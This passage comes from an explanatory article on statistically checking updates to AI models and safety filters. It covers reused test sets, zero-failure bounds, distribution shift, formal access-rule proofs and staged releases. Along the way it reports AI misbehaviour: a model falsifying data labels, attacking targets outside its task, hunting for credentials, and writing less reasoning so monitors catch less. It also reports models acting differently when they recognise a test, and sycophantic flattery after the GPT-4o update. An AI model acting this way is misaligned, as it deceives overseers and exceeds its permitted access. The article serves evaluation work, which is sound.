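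On 210 held-out cases, the agent passed 80.0 per cent after maintenance with ESCROW, 71.0 per cent with the best rival method and 60.0 per cent with procedures edited by human experts. In one smaller run, the gate rejected four of nine rewrites because their performance had fallen too far in some category, although all four had looked good on overall accuracy and cost.

To test repeated updates, Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback, with and without the pool. The pass rate on past cases fell from 85.7 to 70 per cent over the four rounds without the pool, but stayed near 84 per cent with it. This is good evidence that the pool helps the agent retain old fixes, though the system had used these cases to write and check its procedures. On cases it had never used, the pool's advantage after four rounds was only 3.3 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to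 +10.

Fixing the floor within a run doesn't prevent a decline across runs, because each run starts from the latest version. If each run lost 5 per cent of its starting pass rate, twenty runs could in principle leave about 36 per cent of the original rate. The pool makes this much less likely but can't rule it out, because a rewrite that fails a pool case falls no further below the floor if the starting version already fails that case.

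Evaluators could close this gap by storing the first approved version and the best one since, and requiring each run's final version to be no worse than either, within a single margin. They would have to run the stored versions on the current cases, which would add to the cost of evaluation. In ESCROW, evaluation already costs at least ten times as much as everything else in the process combined.

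### What developers learn from a reused test

If developers use the same cases to judge every update, even exact dominance on those cases may stop protecting users. Developers learn something about the test each time they see a result, and they keep the changes that scored well, including some that did so by luck. Test scores can keep rising while performance on other cases stays flat or falls.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much repeated checks can inflate a score. Suppose a company scores content filters on 4,000 messages, and a developer can see the messages but not the correct verdicts. The developer submits 1,000 lists of random verdicts, keeps the lists that score above 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them for each message. By a rough calculation, the combined list would be right on about 61 per cent of the test messages, although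 the method does no better than chance on other messages.

Real developers keep whatever raises the score, although they don't submit random verdicts. The error grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, was designed for machine-learning competitions. It limits what developers can learn from each submission:

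1. Choose a step size η, and set the best loss so far, R, to infinity.
2. Compute the new candidate's average loss on the hidden cases.
3. If this is lower than R by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, make it the new R and publish it.
4. Otherwise, publish the old R again.

Developers therefore learn nothing from small changes in the score. If losses lie between 0 and 1, R can fall only about 1/η times, however many candidates they submit. This limits the number of sequences of feedback they could see, and the test only has to be reliable across those sequences. With a suitable η, the error in R is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n).

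The guarantee covers only the best loss so far, not the losses of candidates that failed to improve on it. A company could run a separate Ladder for each category, but a Ladder only registers improvements. To detect whether a category got worse, the company would still need a non-inferiority test, whose results would also give developers information.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset step and updates R when the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference. Under the random-verdict attack, this version had only a small bias, while the usual scoring method became strongly biased. They then reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so reuse is not always harmful in practice.

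Limits on feedback must apply to the whole organisation. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Ten teams that share their results would weaken a limit set for each team in the same way.

### How many cases repeated checks need

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that tests every new version of a model against the old one and works out in advance how many cases this will take. It can report only "pass" or "fail". After H results, a developer could have seen any of 2^H sequences of passes and fails, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. To estimate one model's accuracy to within ε, with a chance δ of any error, it needs

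n = [ln(number of possible histories) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²).

The logarithm keeps this manageable. For 32 updates, a precision of 5 points and δ = 0.0001, n is 6,279.

Comparing two models to within 1 point takes many more cases. The table shows how many cases are needed for 32 updates at the same δ. The last row is the size of a single-use set multiplied by 32.

| Feedback to developers | Cases needed | Cases needed if at most 10% of answers change |
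|---|---|---|
| None until the set is retired | 267,385 | 29,000 |
| Pass or fail, with a new set after the first pass | 267,385 per set | 29,000 per set |
| Pass or fail after every update | 641,684 | 67,000 |
| Unrestricted, with a new set for every update | 8.6 million in total | 930,000 in total |

The figures in the last column are smaller because two policies that mostly agree are easier to compare, as in any paired test. All the figures are far higher than the 780 paired cases per category in the earlier example. That example allowed a 2-point margin, a 5 per cent error rate and a single use, and it relied on the normal approximation, whereas these bounds hold in the worst case.

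Telling developers "pass" or "fail" after every check requires 2.3 to 2.4 times as many cases as telling them nothing. Replacing the set after each pass avoids the need for a larger set and suits a test that candidates seldom pass, such as one that requires a 10-point gain. If nearly every update passes, replacing the set uses almost as many cases as using fresh ones for each check.

At a precision of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the Ladder needs fewer cases than pass-or-fail results only after more than 2,000 submissions, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of their number. For 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula for the Ladder gives about 283,000 cases, while the pass-or-fail formula gives about 14,500.

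Graders can skip cases where both models give the same answer, since these don't affect the difference in accuracy. If at most 10 per cent of answers change, Renggli and colleagues need only 2,188 new labels per update. This works well for a content filter that either allows or blocks a message, but saves little labelling for a chatbot, whose wording changes almost every time.

In a trial on eight successive models that classified emotions in text, 5,509 test items were enough to compare each model with the one before it to within 2 points. A simpler bound would have required 44,268. The system checks only overall accuracy, so a test of ten categories would need enough cases in each one. The system also assumes that the test cases still resemble those in use, and it can't detect when they no longer do.

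Testing each update on fresh cases requires the most cases, but it lets developers see every result, and the cases reflect changes in use. BAC and BABR use this approach, testing each candidate on patient data collected after the manufacturer proposed it. Limiting feedback requires far fewer cases, but developers who see only "fail" can't tell what they broke. Fixing the number of times a set of cases can be used lets developers predict how many cases they need, provided that someone counts every use, including informal ones.

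Evaluators can combine these methods by giving developers an open regression pool for finding and fixing faults and keeping a separate hidden set for the gate. When the hidden set reaches its limit, they can add it to the open pool and replace it with new cases, much as ease.ml/ci releases its old test sets to developers.

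## Why a pass on tested cases does not establish safety elsewhere

Two candidate policies can give identical results on every test case and behave differently everywhere else. A gate based only on those results must approve both or reject both, even if one is safe and the other is dangerous. Passing the test can still put an upper bound on how common regressions are likely to be if the tested cases resemble the ones the policy will encounter in use. Often they don't, and sometimes evaluators never measure what got worse.

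### Updates with identical results

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, state the problem formally for AI agents that update their own memories or skills. Let r(u) be everything the gate reads about an update u, such as its score on each of a fixed set of replayed tasks. For any two updates u and v,

if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v)) for every decision rule g.

The proposition holds because any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Moving a threshold or recalibrating the scores only changes g, so neither can separate the two updates. When a safe and an unsafe update share the same results, the gate needs other evidence to tell them apart, though the proposition doesn't imply that this happens often.

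Duan and colleagues give an example from a small simulated world, where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The gate used the agent's reward and the number of steps it took. Four updates each earned a reward of 50 in 5 steps. A separate safety score, which the gate did not use, was 50 for two of them and 0 for the other two. Updates with identical results differed in safety in four of the six simulated worlds they searched.

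In the sushi example, the missing evidence was in the agent's path, which someone could have inspected. DoppelVet uses this kind of evidence:

1. It searches for alternatives that give the gate exactly the same results as the proposed update, and picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. A language model reads both records and scores how risky the proposed update is compared with the alternative. It does this twice, with the order reversed, and DoppelVet averages the scores.
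4. DoppelVet keeps the update, rejects it or abstains. It also abstains if it finds no alternative that behaves differently. After a rejection or an abstention, the agent stays as it was.

Duan and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across nine language models, the average AUC in the simulated worlds was 0.762 when the model judged each update alone and 0.940 with DoppelVet. Weaker graders gained most. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.493 to 0.925, while Claude Opus 5 rose only from 0.994 to 0.996. On customer-service conversations, which are harder to judge, the average rose from 0.681 to 0.826.

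In another test, 464 starting programs went through ten rounds of updates. Under the original acceptance rule, 30.39 per cent of them were less safe than at the start in at least one round. With DoppelVet, two programs (0.43 per cent) were. A grader that read each update's behaviour without a comparison reduced the figure to 10.78 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came simply from looking at the behaviour.

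The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. In a stress test with a simulated retail business, agents broke a rule in 7 of 126 conversations with the memories DoppelVet chose, and in 27 of 126 with the alternatives. However, those conversations reused only six pairs of memories, and DoppelVet chose the better memory in five of them. Choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time. In a larger test with 176 conversations, violations fell only from 40 to 34.

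DoppelVet compares behaviour only on the tasks it replays. If two updates behave identically on those tasks but differently elsewhere, no method can distinguish them using the replays alone.

### What zero regressions rule out

Suppose a candidate has no regressions in n independent test cases, drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use. If the true regression rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

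p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the regression rate is no higher than this. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one regression more than 95 per cent of the time.

For a clean test of 1,000 cases, the upper limit on the regression rate is 0.3 per cent. A service that handles ten million requests a day could therefore have up to 30,000 regressions a day. The true number may be zero, and the update may fix many more requests than it breaks, but the clean test doesn't establish either.

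Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is free of the effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Thoroughness matters in policy checks too, because a grader that misses half of all regressions would double the limit from 3/n to 6/n.

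The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. In a dominance check, n is the number of cases in the category. If the 1,000 cases are split equally among ten categories, the limit for each is 3 per cent. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each has to rise to about 5.3 per cent.

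One regression in 1,000 tested cases would raise the upper limit on the overall regression rate from 0.3 to about 0.47 per cent. A strict check passes a candidate with no regressions and rejects one with a single regression, though the evidence about how often each will fail in use is fairly similar.

When test cases are related, a pass sets a weaker upper limit on the failure rate. In an example from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 1,000 related prompts would provide only as much evidence as about 290 independent ones, which raises the limit to roughly 1 per cent.

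Evaluators also have to count bad responses, because users receive individual responses. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave at least one response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. As Kaur points out, the rate that matters to users therefore can't be calculated from the published figures.

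The table, based on Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a test finds no failures. It applies both to harmful answers from one model and to regressions between two models.

| True failure rate | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
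| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 cases. Passing all of them is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and argues that developers should state which failure rates a pass rules out.

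### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the mix of cases in the test matches the mix in use. Suppose a candidate regresses on one kind of request, which makes up 0.3 per cent of the test population. If that kind is 20 times as common in use, the candidate regresses on 6 per cent of requests, or 600,000 of the ten million daily requests.

If no kind of case is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the regression rate in use is at most w × 3/n. If some kind of case occurs in use but never in the test, w has no upper limit, so this formula gives no limit on the regression rate. Running more cases from the same source reduces 3/n but does not change w.

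Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in 1 of every 10,000 test drives, and two controllers behave identically except in snow, where one is much more dangerous. A test of 1,000 random drives has a 90 per cent chance of including no snow at all. The evaluators would then have to give both controllers the same estimated risk, and the estimate would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, averaged over the two controllers, the error is at least

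¼ × δ × L × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where ε is the share of snowy cases in the test, δ is their share in use, L is the extra loss in snow and m is the number of test cases. For an owner who always drives in snow, this comes to about 23 per cent of the extra loss. To have a 95 per cent chance of including even one snowy drive, the evaluators would need about 30,000 drives, which is 3/ε.

The snow example also shows that use differs between owners. A controller could have a very low regression rate across all owners and still be more dangerous on nearly every trip for the few who live where it snows.

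Public safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot requests. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. This is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate attacks. The comparison can't show whether they resemble real attacks.

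Small changes to a case can matter as much as changing its topic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocuous rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified no data labels. By the 3/n rule, the rate in that setting is at most 0.015 per cent. In 10,000 baseline runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17 per cent. The limit was sound for the first setting but did not hold when the prompt lacked the explanation.

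### Rare and severe harms

The worse a harm is, the lower its acceptable rate, and the number of clean cases needed grows in inverse proportion to that rate. If a harm is acceptable at most once in ten million requests, evaluators need about 30 million clean cases to show that a policy meets the standard.

More severe harms also require stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator initially considers it equally likely that the model has a given failure rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 clean cases to justify a release. If it is 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097.

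A test of harmful requests can miss rare failures even when it includes the right requests, because a model's answers to the same request can vary. Angell's team asked five small open models the same 313 harmful questions, first collecting one answer per question and then 10,000 per question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
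| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The questions contained no jailbreaks. Grading errors may account for some of the increase, since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough to count a question as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the questions than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per question. A dominance check with a few runs per case could therefore favour the policy that fails on more questions when millions of people ask them.

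A small test is also likely to miss the most dangerous requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful answer. In a random test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest one is typically among the top 0.1 per cent of all requests. If a deployed model receives ten million requests a day, about 10,000 of them fall in that top group, and some are far riskier than anything in the test.

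A violation that occurs once in a million requests would hardly affect an average or a category score, but it would happen about ten times a day in a system that handles ten million requests daily. That rate may be tolerable for rude answers, but it would not be for answers that help someone make a weapon.

### People who look for weak points

Attackers look for failures that ordinary users meet only by chance. If a candidate policy gives harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of prompts, someone trying prompts at random would need about 330 attempts on average to get one. Someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer, and can then reuse or share the prompt that worked, so a kind of prompt that was rare in the test becomes common in use.

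Drawing more test cases from past traffic doesn't solve this problem, because past attackers were looking for weaknesses in the incumbent. Nobody outside the company can look for weaknesses in the candidate until its release. Known attacks are still worth rerunning, and OpenAI used them as regression tests for Astra, along with new rounds of automated attacks. But passing the old attacks shows only that old weaknesses have not returned. The fixed jailbreak tests described earlier had the same limitation.

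Success rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of similar attacks, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of individual attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and an 88 per cent chance within 1,000.

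Both results are large improvements over Sol, and a developer choosing between the two models should give them a lot of weight. But they don't show that Astra resists every attack that Sol resists.

Testers who imitate attackers can misapply the 3/n rule by counting each attempt as a separate trial. Kaur explains that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the replies to the last, has run only one trial. If ten independent campaigns of this kind all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the next campaign's chance of success is about 26 per cent. This limit applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and methods.

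### Models that recognise a test

A policy can also behave differently because it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report finds that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

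If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, a thousand recognisable tests provide little more information than one. They all measure its behaviour under observation, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only to that behaviour. In the terms used for distribution shift, real use is then a kind of case that never appears in the test.

Researchers disagree about how much today's models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises studies on both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open reasoning models wrote that they were being tested, this had little effect on their benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that models tended to behave more safely when they wrote this, and that doing so made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In another study, training models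 on documents describing how safety tests work raised their safety scores, although the models never mentioned being tested.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to read its written reasoning, but a model can act on that recognition without writing about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to add certain notes to its code during tests and leave them out in real use. In some cases, the model added the notes without mentioning a test in its reasoning. The experiments don't show how often ordinary models do this.

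Test recognition can bias a dominance check even when both policies run on the same cases, because shared cases cancel only errors that affect both policies equally. If the candidate recognises tests more often than the incumbent, it may look safer without being safer in use.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Across all tasks, Astra had 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. To see whether recognition explained the difference, OpenAI left out every task where either model showed signs of it, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. This is good evidence that openly expressed recognition did not cause the improvement, but it can't rule out an effect of recognition that the models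 did not write down.

Apollo found higher rates of test recognition in its own tests, which were designed to tempt models into deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to run them.

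### The GPT-4o update and sycophancy

Evaluators can test a candidate on realistic cases and still miss a regression if they don't measure what got worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the update's results on offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test used in the release decision tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

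OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. By 27 April it was clear that the update was not behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People often like to be agreed with, so a more sycophantic model can look better on those measures. Adding more test users would not have fixed this, and might have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. A dominance check on the same measures would have had the same flaw.

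The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and a new training signal from users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A combined policy therefore needs its own check even if each change has passed one, as did the hip implant that combined three features from earlier devices.

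OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when other results look good. These changes protect against a repeat of that failure but don't identify which other measures are missing, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests "won't catch everything".

### GPT-6 Astra's mixed result

GPT-6 Astra shows the same problem with a measure that OpenAI did track. OpenAI reports that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol on the difficult conversations in its Production Benchmarks. In simulated office work, agents could cause harm by, for example, making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. With the default instructions, Astra had a lower rate than Sol in six of seven categories of unintended outcome, and both had a rate of zero in the seventh, so Astra strictly dominates Sol on those measured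 rates.

These scores do not reflect the fall in monitorability described earlier. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. It can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. The Stack reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning.

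Lower monitorability can also make other results look better. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, but Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This probably matters less for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI found that a monitor could usually detect them without reading the reasoning. It matters more for subtle behaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

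Even in the simulation, Astra did not improve on every measure. It was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If the simulation had counted that behaviour as a separate item, it would not have shown dominance.

OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. OpenAI warned that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, the company will soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

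In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted two other services nearby that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those services in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, since the test covered only two services and an unusual kind of task.

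AISI's results support that caution. AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking tasks, this time in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra still did so in 2 of 500. No real systems were involved, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI is still investigating whether it would do the same in a setting it believed was real.

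## Evidence that reaches past the test set

Evaluators have four main ways to learn about cases they did not test. They can prove that a property holds for every possible input, keep the candidate close to behaviour they have verified, release it in stages, or use the incumbent's operating record. All four depend on assumptions that need checking separately, and proofs are available for only a few kinds of policy.

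### Comparing rules on every possible request

Some safety policies are formal rules, such as the access rules that determine which files an AI agent may open. A computer can compare two sets of these rules on every possible request, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test cases.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers this comparison to customers who are changing their access rules. An example in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* has two rules about starting and stopping servers. Under the existing rule, people may start or stop a server only if its Owner tag matches their username. The new rule covers the same two actions but drops the condition. In logical form, the rules allow a request if

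Old: (action is start or stop) and (owner tag = username)

New: (action is start or stop).

The new rule allows something extra if any request satisfies "New and not Old", which simplifies to

(action is start or stop) and (owner tag ≠ username).

If Alice asks to stop a server tagged "Bob", her request satisfies "New and not Old", so the new rule fails the "no new access" check. No request can satisfy the reverse, "Old and not New", so the new rule still allows everything the old one did.

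Real policies can contain many interacting rules, so engineers leave the search to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver either finds such values, which give the engineers a concrete request to examine, or proves that none exist. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes this search for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. If the solver proves that no request gets different answers from the two sets of rules, the sets are equivalent.

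The comparison tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* has four verdicts. The new rules can be equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, which means that each set allows something the other forbids. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. A developer splits this into three simpler rules:

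- owners may view their photos,
- anyone may view a PNG or JPEG, and
- nobody may view a private photo.

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The tool reports that the three rules are less permissive than the original, because they allow nothing new and the third rule stops owners from seeing their own private photos. When the developer turns that rule into an exception to the second one, the tool proves that the new version is equivalent to the original. The developer could easily have missed the mistake by testing only a few requests.

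These proofs can be fast. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) applied a demonstration tool to eight sample Cedar applications. Each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

If allowing a request is the only loss that counts, passing the "no new access" check means that the new rules weakly dominate the old ones on every possible request. The check has no margin for new access, so small expansions can't add up over many updates. But rules that forbid everything would also pass, as they would pass any check that measures only harm. If every newly blocked request also counted as a loss, only rules equivalent to the old ones could pass.

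Evaluators can avoid both problems by writing down what the rules must achieve. *AutoCedar* (2026), in which a language model drafts access rules, relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies. A team could write one policy that allows only the requests that must stay possible, and another that allows every request that may ever be permitted. The solver can then check that the candidate allows everything in the first policy and nothing outside the second.

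AWS uses an upper limit of this kind, called a reference policy. The reference policy typically allows a broad set of actions but denies a few dangerous ones, such as handing a sensitive role to another service. Comparing a candidate with it catches a dangerous permission even if the incumbent already had that permission.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the rules but not the facts the service feeds into them. If Alice can edit tags, she can tag Bob's server with her own name, and even the old rule will let her stop the server.

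Missing facts can also reverse the comparison. The solver checks only data that fit the schema, which declares the fields each record must have. Suppose the schema requires every photo to have a privacy setting, but a software fault leaves one without it. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, as *How We Built Cedar* explains. Under the developer's three rules, the ban on private photos produces an error, so Cedar skips it and the rule for PNG and JPEG files lets a stranger see the photo. Under the original policy, the error occurs in the only rule that could have let the stranger see it, so Cedar refuses the request. The three rules are stricter than the original on all valid data but looser on this record.

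The software that makes and enforces decisions is another possible source of error. Torlak proved that the translation from Cedar rules to formulas is correct. The proofs caught subtle bugs during development, but they do not cover the solver. Engineers test Cedar's production code against the verified model using random inputs, which is weaker than a proof. The application also has to consult Cedar before every action and obey the answer. An agent with its own database password can bypass the rules.

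A policy that allows less is not always safer. Suppose an AI agent monitors a company's servers, and new rules let it start servers but no longer stop them. The rules pass the "no new access" check, but the agent can't shut down a server that an attacker has taken over. Protective actions such as shutting down a server belong on the list of requests that must stay possible.

Solvers also need rules with an exact meaning, so they can't compare two versions of a chatbot's refusals, or two lists of plain-English intents that a language model interprets, such as those in Persona Guardrail.

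### Keeping the candidate close to verified behaviour

SPIBB copies the incumbent's behaviour where records are scarce. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead limits how far training on a new task can change each parameter, or number, in the incumbent's neural network. It proves that every policy within these limits is safe on the incumbent's original task.

1. Engineers supply a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
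2. It looks for the largest box around the incumbent's parameters in which every policy gives the safe actions enough total probability in each listed state. To check a whole box at once, it passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.
3. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, but after each step the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge.

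"Enough" probability means more than M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. Suppose M is 3 and a state has three safe actions and one unsafe action. If the safe actions have a total probability above 0.75, at least one of them must have a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe action's must be below 0.25. A policy that always takes its most probable action will therefore choose a safe one.

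The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, correct labels, and at least one safe action in every listed state. When deployed, the policy must take its most probable action instead of choosing at random. The incumbent must already meet the probability threshold, because a box centred on an unsafe policy cannot be safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, which are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, whose positions also change. The table shows the retrained agents' average results on the original task over ten training runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but does not forbid them.

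| Result on the original task | Ordinary retraining | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: listed states where the agent acts safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: games without a fall | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: reward (incumbent 1.00) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Poisoned Apple: listed states where the agent acts safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: games without a poisoned apple | 100% | 100% | 100% |
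| Poisoned Apple: reward (incumbent 1.96) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |

In Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining left the agent unsafe in only 12 per cent of the listed states, but it fell in nine games out of ten because its usual path went through them. In Poisoned Apple, the agents trained by the other two methods would have acted unsafely in 7 per cent of the listed states but never reached those states during a game, so watching the games would not have revealed the problem. SafeAdapt rules out such hidden faults because it checks every listed state, including those the agent doesn't usually reach.

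Despite the limits on training, SafeAdapt earned as much reward on the new tasks as ordinary retraining in both games. On the original Poisoned Apple task, however, its reward fell to less than half of the incumbent's. The candidate would pass a dominance check on safety alone but fail one that also included usefulness.

SafeAdapt's guarantee does not cover the new task, so the agent could still fall into a hole that was not there before. The method is also harder to apply to larger systems. It kept its perfect safety record on Frozen Lake grids of up to eight by eight squares, with a modest drop in performance on the new task, but nobody can list every conversation in which a chatbot might do harm. The ranges in step 2 become less precise in larger networks, which shrinks the box and leaves less room to learn.

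### Releasing the candidate in stages

If a proof isn't feasible, operators can run the candidate on real cases while limiting the harm it can do. Uber does this with a filter, described in *Persona Guardrail*, that blocks requests and responses if they are malicious or outside an AI agent's job.

A candidate filter first has to meet preset thresholds on three pools of cases. The "golden" pool contains clear-cut examples and protects against regressions. The adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production pool is a sample of live traffic. Examples that prompted the change can't appear in the pools used to evaluate it. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign must be kept together, either with the examples that prompted the change or in the evaluation pools. Otherwise the candidate could pass by handling cases almost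 identical to those behind the change.

After a human review, the candidate goes into a shadow run. It classifies a sample of live traffic, but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. Both filters process the same messages, so operators get a paired comparison on the real mix of cases without exposing anyone to the candidate's mistakes.

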